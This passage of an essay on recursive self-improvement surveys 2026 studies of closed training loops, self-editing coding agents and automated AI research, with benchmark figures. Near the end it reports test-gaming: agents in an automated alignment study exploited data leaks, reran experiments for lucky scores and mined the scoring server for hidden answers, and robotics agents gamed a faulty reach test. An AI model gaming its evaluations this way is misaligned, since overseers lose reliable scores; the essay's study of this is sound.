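Li and colleagues illustrate the closed case with a model they trained to judge whether answers met a user's requirements, such as being concise. In one version, the judge had to infer the requirements from the conversation, and it trained repeatedly on its own earlier judgements. It accepted fewer answers in each round until it rejected nearly everything, even though the answers stayed the same. Each critique looked reasonable on its own, so nothing inside the loop revealed the problem. Li and colleagues give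 no figures for this experiment, and the inequality doesn't predict whether a judge would become stricter or more lenient. But the example shows how a group of agents could mistake a change in its standards for a change in the quality of its work.

They recommend keeping the judge fixed, and count a frozen judge as an external signal. But a frozen copy of the model that the loop started with shouldn't count as external, because everything in the loop still derives from that model. Such a judge could stop the agents from becoming worse than the original model, but it couldn't give them more information about the world than that model had. For that, it would need something the original model lacked, such as a marking scheme written by an expert.

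### How a closed loop can still raise test scores

These proofs don't rule out improvement in a closed loop. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes loops in which one model proposes tasks, solves them and verifies the solutions. All three roles use the same weights, but proposing and verifying are often easier than solving.

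A model in a closed loop can still use one skill to build another. For example, it can multiply 83 by 97 to get 8,051, then set itself the task of finding the factors of 8,051. Because it already has the answer, it can mark its own attempts and practise until it gets better at factoring, though it learns nothing about the outside world.

A loop can also improve by voting. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the paper on the Moltbook trilemma, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, without any outside answers. One copy wrote maths questions, another answered each question several times, and the most common answer counted as correct. With the paper's method for choosing samples and deciding when to stop, the average score on seven maths tests rose from 42.6% to 53.6%.

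Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly on each independent attempt. The majority answer from 25 attempts is then right about 85% of the time, so training on it can make single attempts more reliable. But if the chance is only 40%, the majority is right about 15% of the time, and training on it makes the model worse. Majority voting can therefore improve a model on questions it usually gets right, but it can't correct a mistake the model usually makes.

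### Why the gains run out

To detect when a loop has stopped producing anything new, Wang and colleagues train a separate small model on each round's questions and answers and see how well it predicts the next round's. They call the increase in difficulty the learnable information gain. If the small model has learned the old distribution exactly, the gain is

D(new‖old) + H(new) − H(old)

The first term measures how far the data distribution has moved, and the other two measure the change in its entropy, or variety. In a contracting loop, the distribution moves no further in each round than in the one before, and the change in entropy doesn't grow. Wang and colleagues prove that the gain can't grow in such a loop. If both changes shrink to zero, the gain does too. New data from outside the loop moves the distribution again, so the gain can recover.

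The proof assumes the contraction rather than explaining it, so it shows less than it seems to. The gain also measures novelty rather than truth, so a loop that suddenly began to write unfamiliar nonsense would score well.

The experiments are more informative. In the simplest version of the loop, the model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark peaked at 43.0% in the fourth round and fell to 28.9% by the fifteenth. The gain had reached zero in round three, before the decline began. The model's solutions also became more alike. In eight attempts at a problem, it used an average of 2.6 different correct methods at the peak and 1.4 at the end.

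However, this version checked its answers against the true ones, so it wasn't a closed loop, and the data-processing inequality can't explain its decline. Similarly, the success rate of Lin's programming model collapsed even though its reward was accurate. An accurate signal evidently doesn't help for long if the model keeps practising the same things. Liu and colleagues cite another loop in which the proposer tended towards trivial tasks, such as a function that returns its input. Better methods reduce the decline. R-Diverse, the best of the earlier methods that Wang and colleagues tested, fell only from 49.9% to 45.5%.

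When their loop ran out of new material, Wang and colleagues added questions from public collections of maths problems, leaving out the published answers so the model had to work them out. Its average on the seven tests rose by another 2.1 points, to 55.7%. This supports the claim that outside data helps, though the model had gained much more, 11 points, without it.

### Copies, other models and private data

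If agents that prompt one another are all copies of one model, everything they write in a closed loop depends on the world only through the same weights. The information their output contains about the world is therefore at most I(*X*;*W*), however many copies there are. The copies can correct one another, and their discussion may extract more of what the weights contain, as voting does. But if the weights contain an outdated price, the copies have no way to find the current one.

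Differently trained models can raise the ceiling. For two models with weights *W*₁ and *W*₂,

I(*X*;*W*₁,*W*₂) = I(*X*;*W*₁) + I(*X*;*W*₂|*W*₁)

The last term is the information the second model has that the first lacks. It might be large if one model trained on a hospital's records and the other on public web pages, and small if both trained on nearly the same text. Once the models have shared all their information, the limit on what they can learn is higher than before but still fixed.

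Language models may share mistakes as well as knowledge. Zenil and colleagues had 26 versions of language models predict simple sequences of digits, then examined the part of their predictions that no mixture of simple rules could explain. These deviations correlated at 0.47 between models from the same family and 0.29 between models from different families. The group calls this finding exploratory because it chose the test after another had found no family effect. Even so, the finding is a reason to be careful about letting one model check another from the same family.

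Private data can help even if the agents are identical. In *SCOPE* (2026), one agent reads a document and writes a question about it, and a judge that has also seen the document writes the marking scheme. The solver sees only the question and has to search for the missing facts. The useful signal is the part of the marking scheme that depends on the document and can't be inferred from the question. That information comes from whoever wrote the document, and the agents turn it into exercises for the solver.

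According to *PACE*, external tools and code execution can also take a team past the limit on passing messages. But tools help for different reasons. A thermometer gives the agents a fact they couldn't have worked out, while a calculator gives them one they could have worked out with enough time.

### What AlphaZero learned from the rules

The best reply to the proofs relies on that difference. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and became better than any human by playing against itself. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AlphaZero learned little or nothing by the standard measures of information, because the rules and the training program are short, and the trained network follows from them and some random numbers. Yet the network clearly contains a great deal of knowledge about chess that its designers didn't have.

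AlphaZero doesn't violate the data-processing inequality. The rules of chess determine the best moves in any position, so someone with unlimited computing power would have no uncertainty about them. The mutual information between the best moves and the network's weights is therefore zero both before and after training, and the inequality holds. Players with limited computing power can still be extremely uncertain about the best move, and the inequality doesn't account for the computation needed to find it.

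Zenil and colleagues make the same distinction using a list with one marked entry. If the list has 1,024 entries, it contains 10 bits of information about where the mark is. Someone who has checked half the entries has learned 5.5 bits on average. If they read the rest, they will know where the mark is, although the list contains no more information than before.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of what a learner with limited computing power can learn from data. They consider only programs that run within a time limit and pick the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the program and the details it fails to predict. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, or learnable structure. The unpredicted details are noise for this learner.

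Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, the models quickly learned a simple pattern. With rule 30, they made no progress, as if the last row were random. With rule 54, they kept improving slowly and learned a lot of structure. All three rules are short and deterministic, so computation can produce something worth learning, but it can also produce a trivial pattern or apparent noise. High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for another task.

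More computation can also extract more from the same evidence. In an experiment by Zenil and colleagues, a small neural network given the first 16 digits of a binary sequence predicted the next 64 with 54% accuracy, little better than guessing. A method that searched a large set of possible rules and averaged the predictions of those that fitted the 16 digits reached 75%. The true rule was in that set, which gave the method an advantage.

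The same reply applies to mathematics. The axioms determine whether a proof is valid, even if nobody has found it yet. Agents can write thousands of attempted proofs, use a proof checker to reject the invalid ones, and so establish theorems that no person knew. The 10,000-agent work on the Navier–Stokes problem is work of this kind, since a proof doesn't require measuring a real fluid.

A closed loop can therefore go beyond human knowledge by drawing new conclusions from evidence people have already recorded. People have recorded far more evidence than anyone has thought through, and language models have trained on much of it. Agents could find a connection that no scientist has noticed between two published experiments. They would still be limited by the information they started with.

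### Questions that still need evidence

The inequality still limits what the agents can learn when the information they have is consistent with more than one answer. Discussion alone cannot establish a patient's blood pressure this morning, the outcome of a trial that nobody has run, or whether customers will like a new product. The agents can make a good prediction from what they know, but they can't improve it indefinitely without new observations.

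In another experiment, Zenil and colleagues compared three loops that tried to identify the hidden rule behind a binary sequence, and they repeated the comparison for 48 rules. Each loop started with eight digits and received one more in each of 14 rounds.

| Source of each new digit | Agreement with the digits accepted | Accuracy on 64 further digits | Rules identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own prediction | 100% | 53.8% | 2.1% |
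| The true sequence, at a random position | 100% | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| The true sequence, at the most uncertain position | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As expected, the loops with real data did better. The agreement column is more useful because it shows that all three loops fitted their evidence perfectly, including the one that made up its evidence. So agents can't tell how much they know about the world from how well their beliefs fit together.

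AlphaZero avoided this problem because its rules described its world completely and correctly. Finzi and colleagues call its learning environment closed, while Zenil and colleagues say its loop wasn't closed because the player couldn't change what counted as a win, but they agree about how it learned. For most subjects, nobody can write down rules that complete. Agents could practise medicine on simulated patients, but they would also learn the simulator's mistakes. General intelligence would also require agents to judge success in fields where nobody has defined it for them, and if they write the definition themselves, they might make it easier to satisfy.

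Zenil and colleagues state in their subtitle that self-improvement and the singularity are "not near" without a method of building and testing explicit models of the world, but their argument is more modest. They accept that a neural network might learn to build and test such models, and they describe Fable and Astra as better candidates than purely statistical models. They also insist that a loop can be open without human involvement, for example if agents read instruments or run their own experiments.

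Such agents can need fewer experiments if they choose them well. In the experiment with hidden rules, the loop that queried the most uncertain digit averaged 5.0 rounds to find the rule, compared with about 7.3 for the loop given random digits.

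## Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent's harness is ordinary code, so a coding agent can edit its own harness. It can then test the new version on programming tasks, and the results supply the outside information that a closed loop lacks. If agents that program better are also better at improving themselves, the gains from one round should help with the next, as premise 4 requires.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a strict version of this idea, the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its code only after proving that the change would help. In practice, nobody can prove this for an agent built on a language model. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test of whether the agent performed better after the change.

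### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The search starts with an archive containing one simple agent. The agent can run commands and edit files, but its editor can only replace whole files. Each round has four steps.

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the task's hidden tests, and proposes one general improvement.
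3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well. The system stores every child that can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The last step allows a bad score to lead somewhere good later. For a parent that solves a share *α* of its tasks and has *n* working children, the chance of selection is proportional to

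1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine children is about as likely to be picked as one that solves 20% and has none.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in six programming languages, success rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents improved their harness while the weights of the underlying models stayed fixed. For example, they made the editor able to replace a few lines, added retries for when a fix turned out to be empty, and had a model choose the best of several attempts.

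Human engineers had already built an open-source agent that did about as well, solving 51% of the same SWE-bench tasks with the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The automated search took about two weeks and cost $22,000.

The gains also look larger on the tasks that guided the search. The starting agent solved about 14% of both those tasks and the full Polyglot benchmark, while the best Polyglot agent solved 38% of those tasks and 30.7% of the full benchmark. The gain on the full benchmark was therefore nearly a third smaller. The SWE-bench figure has no similar check.

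Some of the improvements worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. But with either of two Claude models, the agent that had evolved on Polyglot using OpenAI's o3-mini beat the starting agent by only about one percentage point.

### How much the recursion added

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts mattered by running versions with one part removed or changed. The Polyglot figures here come from the tasks used in the search.

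| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, newest working agent is the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row matters most for recursive self-improvement. When the original agent made every edit, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. So about two-fifths of the full system's gain seems to come from letting improved agents make the edits, and the rest from trying many changes and keeping the good ones.

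The archive mattered even more. About half of all child agents lost the ability to edit code, and others got worse in less obvious ways. Without an archive, the next agent has to build on those flaws.

Each version ran for the same number of rounds, but the full system cost more than twice as much as the versions with a fixed editor or no archive, partly because better agents cost more to run. The size of the recursive gain is therefore uncertain, though three full runs on Polyglot gave similar results, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

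The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later systems that changed other parts of the search. The Huxley-Gödel Machine takes an agent's descendants into account when choosing parents, and Live-SWE-Agent makes itself new tools while it works on a task.

### Editing the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine's task is programming, which is also the skill it needs to improve itself. Most fields don't offer this advantage. An agent that got better at writing poetry, for example, wouldn't necessarily get better at editing its own code. People also wrote the instructions o1 followed to look for improvements, and the agents couldn't change them.

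*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that proposes improvements, and it can edit either part. On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original system's.

The group also tried two tasks outside ordinary programming: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the median score over five runs for the systems that evolved.

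| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Progress in paper review looks greater than it was because the starting agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format, whereas random guessing would be right half the time. The hyperagents' lead over the version that people had adapted was also not statistically significant, so their advantage over it is that nobody had to adapt them.

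The next experiment tested whether agents could learn to improve. The group took hyperagents from the first two tasks, froze the part that proposes improvements (the improver), and used it for 50 rounds on the new task of grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. The score rose from zero to 63%, while the median score with the original improver stayed at zero. Transferring only the improver worked almost as well as transferring the whole hyperagent (62%), while transferring only the part that does the task gave 10%.

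The transferred improvers had built tools to track scores and had kept notes on what had gone wrong. According to one note, the latest version was accepting 94% of papers because an earlier edit had overcorrected. Habits like these could plausibly help in many fields. But reviewing papers and grading proofs are similar tasks, since both require reading a text and giving a verdict in a fixed format. An improver that had learned to fix the format in one would have a large advantage in the other.

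### Sharing experience between lineages

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent can inherit improvements only from its ancestors. If an agent on another branch develops a better editor, the first agent has to develop it again for itself.

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) lets branches share what they have learned. In each round, the system selects two parents that score well and solve a different mix of tasks than other agents do. Each parent then sees the other's code changes, failed attempts and test results before it edits itself.

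The best agent solved 71.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for the group's version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. On Polyglot, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%. Both methods used the same number of agents and cost about the same, $13,000 per run on SWE-bench. The best SWE-bench agent combined ideas from 17 earlier agents, compared with 9 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Human-designed agents scored 71.8% and 52.0% on the two benchmarks, but they used GPT-5 while the evolved agents used Claude models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness.

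Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *The View from Nowhere*, went further by comparing how the whole population had handled a task before changing one agent. Their method raised the success rate on SWE-bench from 52.0% to 72.1%, while Group-Evolving Agents, using the same DeepSeek models, reached 68.9%. On Polyglot, their method raised the rate from 65.1% to 96.7%, while Group-Evolving Agents reached 90.8%. Their method also used 36% fewer tokens on SWE-bench and 59% fewer on Polyglot.

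Counting how often each outcome occurred, or identifying what separated the successes from the failures, helped. Giving the model that diagnosed failures a separate summary of every agent's attempt produced no better results than giving it the two parents' records, so more reading alone didn't explain the improvement. This is good evidence that agents can learn from one another through a shared record of tested work, which the agents on Moltbook lacked.

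### Gains in one skill and losses in another

All these systems received scores from the kind of task they were meant to improve at. *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also tested agents without such scores. It gave a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, a minimal harness and up to 30 hours to improve itself. The agent could edit the harness, train its own weights, or both, and each new version took over the work. It could also run experiments and write its own tests, but in the runs below it never learned which benchmarks the researchers would use. The system accepted any update that ran, whether or not it improved the agent.

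In one run the agent chose what to improve, and in three others it received a broad goal. The table shows the percentage of questions or tasks it got right on graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), competition maths (AIME 2026), command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). The average gives each benchmark equal weight.

| Goal | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SimpleQA | Average |
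|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 | 53.2 |
| Agent's own choice | 73.2 | 56.7 | 9.0 | 77.2 | 54.0 |
| Reasoning | 69.2 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 80.0 | 52.3 |
| Tool use | 70.2 | 70.0 | 14.6 | 80.0 | 58.7 |
| Knowledge | 53.0 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 88.0 | 53.3 |

When the agent chose its own goal, it gained 8 points in science but lost almost 5 on factual questions, and its average score barely changed. The knowledge run gained 6 points on factual questions and lost 12 in science. Some of the smaller changes may be noise, since each row comes from one run and the maths test has only 30 questions.

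These losses matter for general intelligence because a loop can keep raising the score it tracks while the agent becomes less general. Instructions alone don't prevent this. Every goal included an instruction to preserve the agent's other abilities, but the agent couldn't see the scores that would have revealed the damage.

Direct feedback didn't always help either. In a separate run, the agent had to improve on SimpleQA and could request its score, but finished at 65.6%, about 16 points below where it started. Stronger models weren't consistently better at improving the small model, though they stopped much earlier, with GPT-5.6 Sol using little more than one of its 30 hours.

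One remedy would be to keep all the versions and send each question to the one best suited to it, as the patchwork hypothesis suggests. Taking the best result in each column would give an average of about 61. But that figure assumes a perfect router and relies on winners chosen after the results were known.

### 123 rounds without success

Software is a favourable case because tests take few resources and give exact results. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes an attempt to apply the same approach to a simulated household robot. Agents watched the robot fail, wrote new skills, installed other AI models and tested each change. The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about 15 steps.

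The agents discovered some abilities by themselves. When the robot couldn't see the bottles, they found and repaired a planning model and wrote a skill for looking around. But after 123 rounds and several weeks, the robot had never completed the fridge task. Wang identifies three main causes.

The first was that the robot's vision models could find shelves but not reliably identify the top one. The agents tried to compensate with geometric rules, but the resulting code, about 3,000 lines long, still failed. Wang tried a different kind of vision model on four recorded views, and it identified the right shelf in all of them. The agents kept trying to repair the old models, and the new kind entered the project only after a person suggested it.

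Early failures also hid later ones. Suppose only 5% of attempts reach the grasping step, and 20% of attempts that grasp the object finish the task. Raising the success rate for grasping from 50% to 80% would raise overall success only from 0.5% to 0.8%. The agents would also learn nothing about grasping from the other 95% of attempts. In the real run, most fridge attempts failed at the first step, so nearly all the accepted changes concerned perception.

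The tests were also faulty. One counted the robot as within reach of an object if it was inside an imaginary sphere, so the agents learned to park it exactly on the sphere's surface, where it still couldn't grasp anything. The system's memory recorded some untried ideas as failures, which discouraged the agents from trying them later. People made 113 repairs to the tests, memory and instructions, about two for every change the agents got accepted.

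This was one run with no comparison group, so it can't show that a stronger agent would also have failed. Wang also cites ENPIRE, a system in which coding agents, helped by automatic resets and checks, reached near-perfect success on real robot tasks. The difference suggests that much of the work in a new field is building a reliable verifier. In Wang's project, people had to do that work even though agents wrote all the robot's skills.

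### A plan to build general intelligence from published papers

Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher, wants groups of agents to apply this method to general intelligence. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, he proposes that they take one mechanism at a time, such as a new way of reasoning or managing memory, from published papers. The agents would add it to their own system, OmegaHive, compare the new version with the old, tune it, and then keep it, set it aside or reject it.

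The plan accounts for trade-offs like those in RSI-Env by calling for tests of many abilities, from solving mazes to doing science, and giving the weakest abilities at least as much weight as the average. It also includes fresh problems that agents can't memorise. But when Goertzel published the plan, the test suite still had to be built. His team was experimenting with early versions and had no results to report.

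If general intelligence appears only when many mechanisms work together, testing them one by one would reject useful ones. Goertzel replies that a good mechanism should help on at least some tests by itself. He also proposes testing combinations, but three mechanisms give eight combinations, counting the system with none of them, and 20 give more than a million. The agents would have to guess which ones to try.

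People would still choose the direction, judge unclear results and help when the agents got stuck. Goertzel expects each new mechanism to make the system smarter and so better at adding the next one, but he calls this a hypothesis that remains to be demonstrated.

### Whether later rounds gain more

Slower progress alone wouldn't disprove the hypothesis, because even a random search slows down. If every round produced an agent of random quality, the chance that round *n* set a new record would be 1/*n*. Over 80 rounds we would expect about five records, three of them in the first ten rounds and fewer than one in the last 40. To see what recursion adds, we have to compare a self-improving system with one whose improver stays the same.

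The Darwin Gödel Machine compares a system that rewrites its own improver with a version whose improver is fixed. Progress levelled off early in the fixed version. In the full system's SWE-bench run, the line leading to the best agent had a setback at round 56 but later beat every earlier agent. Recursion therefore seems to have prolonged progress, but the later gains were no larger than the earlier ones.

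Weng and colleagues report faster gains in the middle and later rounds, and suggest this is because the agents had accumulated more ideas to combine. But the gains could also have sped up because the researchers switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, two-thirds of the way through the SWE-bench run and halfway through the Polyglot run.

When Yan and colleagues ran Group-Evolving Agents on Polyglot without changing the model, the best agent appeared in round 13 with a score of 91.7%, and none of the remaining seven rounds produced a better one. Their own method solved every task used in the search by round 2, so the benchmark couldn't measure further progress.

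The maths-grading results also suggest that gains shrink. Hyperagents with a transferred improver reached 63% after 50 rounds. In a separate experiment, where the improver could keep editing itself, they reached 64% after 200 rounds. Hyperagents that started from scratch reached 61%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier experience gave the agents a head start, but there is little sign that it raised their final scores. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

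Only RSI-Env shows steady gains, and only over two steps, which are too few to establish a trend. In its knowledge run, a change to the harness raised the agent's SimpleQA score from 82% to 85%. The new version then wrote 48 training examples and used them to update its own weights, which raised the score to 88%. By the end of the run, however, the agent had become much worse at science.

The fixed weights may explain part of the slowdown. In the SWE-bench runs by Yan and colleagues, the best agent solved 75.0% of the search tasks with their method and 70.0% with Group-Evolving Agents. But the share of tasks that at least one agent in the population solved was almost the same, at 85.0% and 84.2%. The better method mostly gathered existing abilities into one agent, and every version of the harness failed on about 15% of the tasks. To get further, agents may have to improve how the model itself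 is trained.

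## Automated AI research with a score to raise

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released a small program that lets an agent try to improve how a model is trained.

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) gives an agent a script that trains a small language model. The agent edits the script, trains a model for five minutes and checks how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. It keeps the change if the score improves and undoes it otherwise, then tries another. It runs about 100 of these experiments a night. The agent may rewrite anything in the script, but it may not edit the file that prepares the data and computes the score. A person writes the agent's instructions.

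The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of the unseen text. A model that predicts well needs fewer bits, so a lower score is better.

*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes worth keeping. Karpathy then applied those changes to a larger model. The *Leaderboard* for nanochat, his training project, records how long eight GPUs take to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, about 11%. The changes came from a private version of autoresearch, so the published program may not reproduce them exactly.

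With 700 experiments, some changes will look good by luck. Even if every change were useless and the scores varied only at random, the best would look about three standard deviations better than average. One researcher quoted by VentureBeat worried that so many experiments would "spoil" the validation set in this way. The test on the larger model is a good answer to that worry, because changes the agent found using a 12-layer model and a text-prediction score also helped a 24-layer model reach a target based on 22 other evaluations.

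The 11% looks modest next to what people were finding at the time. Six days earlier, Karpathy had switched to a better dataset that another user had found, which cut the record by about 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02. The agent in the public version of autoresearch couldn't have found that improvement because it isn't allowed to change the data file.

Kahn also points out that the agent improved a much smaller model, not itself, so the next experiment started with a better training script but the same agent.

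### Research or tuning

Critics objected that AI companies had been doing this for years with AutoML, software that automatically tries out model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that one such method, neural architecture search, was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet. But on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, he conceded that without more specific instructions the agent seemed to default to "something resembling hyperparameter tuning", which means adjusting settings such as the size of the model or how much each training step changes the weights.

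In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested the objection on autoresearch itself. They gave each method 24 hours of training time and ran it three times. The older methods could adjust only 14 settings, within ranges people had chosen.

| Method | Best score, bits per byte (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting script | 0.991 |
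| Random settings | 0.9873 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing the code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, an older tuning method | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES, another older method, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

Claude and TPE effectively tied, because the difference between them was much smaller than the variation between runs. So on this task, being free to write any code had no advantage over tuning 14 settings. Combining Claude with CMA-ES worked best, improving on the starting script by about a fifth more than either Claude alone or TPE did. CMA-ES keeps a running estimate of where the good settings are, and on 30% of trials Claude could see that estimate and replace the settings CMA-ES proposed with its own.

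Smaller models seem to have struggled to keep track of past results. In two methods built on a 27-billion-parameter model, 48% and 61% of trials ran out of memory, even though the model could read the results of every earlier trial. With random settings, 56% of trials ran out of memory. When Claude edited the code, 5% did.

Karpathy's second round is better evidence that the agent can do more than tuning. It cut the training time again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65, and wrote new architecture code, some of which helped. But Karpathy had told it to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a project in which people compete to train a similar model quickly. METR (2026) counts 36 contributors to that competition, who cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026. Prime Intellect ran agents on a version of the same competition, for about 10,000 runs, and found that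 they were very good at combining methods but depended on new human records to keep improving.

The loop is still useful where a score exists. Karpathy expects it to work on any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. Willison reports that Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a variant to make the company's template software 53% faster.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

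Karpathy wanted the next version to resemble a research community instead of a single PhD student. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported something similar in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend.

The problem is called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak teacher model labels examples, a stronger student model trains on those labels, and the researcher tries to get the student to do better than the teacher. This setup stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In the main test, the models had to pick the better of two chat replies. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion.

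The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (achieved − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

*Weak* is the teacher's accuracy, *achieved* is the student's accuracy after it learns from the teacher, and *ceiling* is the accuracy the student would reach by training on the true answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. If the student reaches 65%, it has recovered 5 of the 20 points, so the PGR is 0.25.

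Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five further days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. With the made-up accuracies above, these scores would correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%.

The comparison somewhat favours the agents, which had many more hours, could start from the people's code, and were free to invent methods while the people tuned existing ones. A gap that large would still be hard to explain by the extra hours alone.

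One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, treats the teacher's label as unreliable evidence and weighs it against the student's own prediction before training. Suppose the teacher labels reply A as better and is right 70% of the time on such questions, but the student gives B an 80% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, B then has a 63% chance, so the method trains the student towards B despite the teacher's label. The agents also had to estimate the teacher's reliability without seeing any true answers.

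### What the agents shared

Each agent worked in its own sandbox. It could post findings to a shared forum, upload its code for the others to reuse, and send predictions to a server that held the true answers and returned only a score. Sharing worked best when every agent had a full local copy of the findings. Agents that had to query a database tended to search by keyword, and so missed results they didn't know to look for.

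Each agent also got a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internals) or reweighting the training data. A second team of nine agents without these directions soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the student train on its own predictions. It still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which puts it somewhere under 0.69. The starting directions therefore seem to have raised the score by nearly 0.3, though with only one team of each kind, some of that difference could be luck.

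More guidance than this made the results worse. When Wen and colleagues prescribed a sequence of steps, the agents rushed from a plan to a full experiment. Without prescribed steps, they first ran a small test of whatever the idea depended on. A large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also did badly, partly because many of them sounded principled but didn't work.

### Results that stayed in the laboratory

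Wen and colleagues tested two of the methods on new subjects, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The better one scored 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse than its teacher on code.

They also tried the 0.78 method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. This is because the method can change the teacher's label only when the student fairly strongly prefers the other reply, and the model's preferences on the production data were weak. In the example with replies A and B, if the student gives them equal chances, Bayes' rule returns the teacher's 70% for A, and the label stays the same. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of measuring the model's preferences was too crude. Anthropic's summary calls the method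 that failed the agents' most effective one, but the full report identifies it as the 0.78 method, so the 0.97 method may still do better.

The agents also cheated. Some found patterns in the data that revealed the answers without help from the teacher, some reran an experiment until they got a lucky score, and some used the scoring server to work out hidden answers. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new tricks, and limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

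Part of the problem was that the agents could check their predictions against the test set as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made it a validation set in practice. The 0.97 is therefore probably too high, and the scores on maths and code are better guides. Even testing on unfamiliar data doesn't always expose shortcuts. In maths and coding, some also worked on the harder questions the researchers had set aside to catch them.

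### Evaluation as the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations. At $22 an hour, agents let a laboratory try far more ideas than its staff could, and many varied attempts may make up for poor judgement about which ideas are promising. But the agents will also exploit flaws in the score, so somebody has to design one that still measures useful progress after hundreds of attempts to raise it.

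This changes what people do more than it removes them. They no longer have to approve each experiment, so the loop spends almost no time waiting for them. But they still wrote the test before the loop started, inspected the winning methods afterwards, and repaired the test when they found cheating. People's work had shifted in the same way in the robotics project with 113 human repairs.

Anthropic suggests that if agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked in every field, people could use it to train agents to judge research that has no clear score. The failed transfer to Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that such a method is some way off. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that relying on agents for such research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

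### Ten alignment failures

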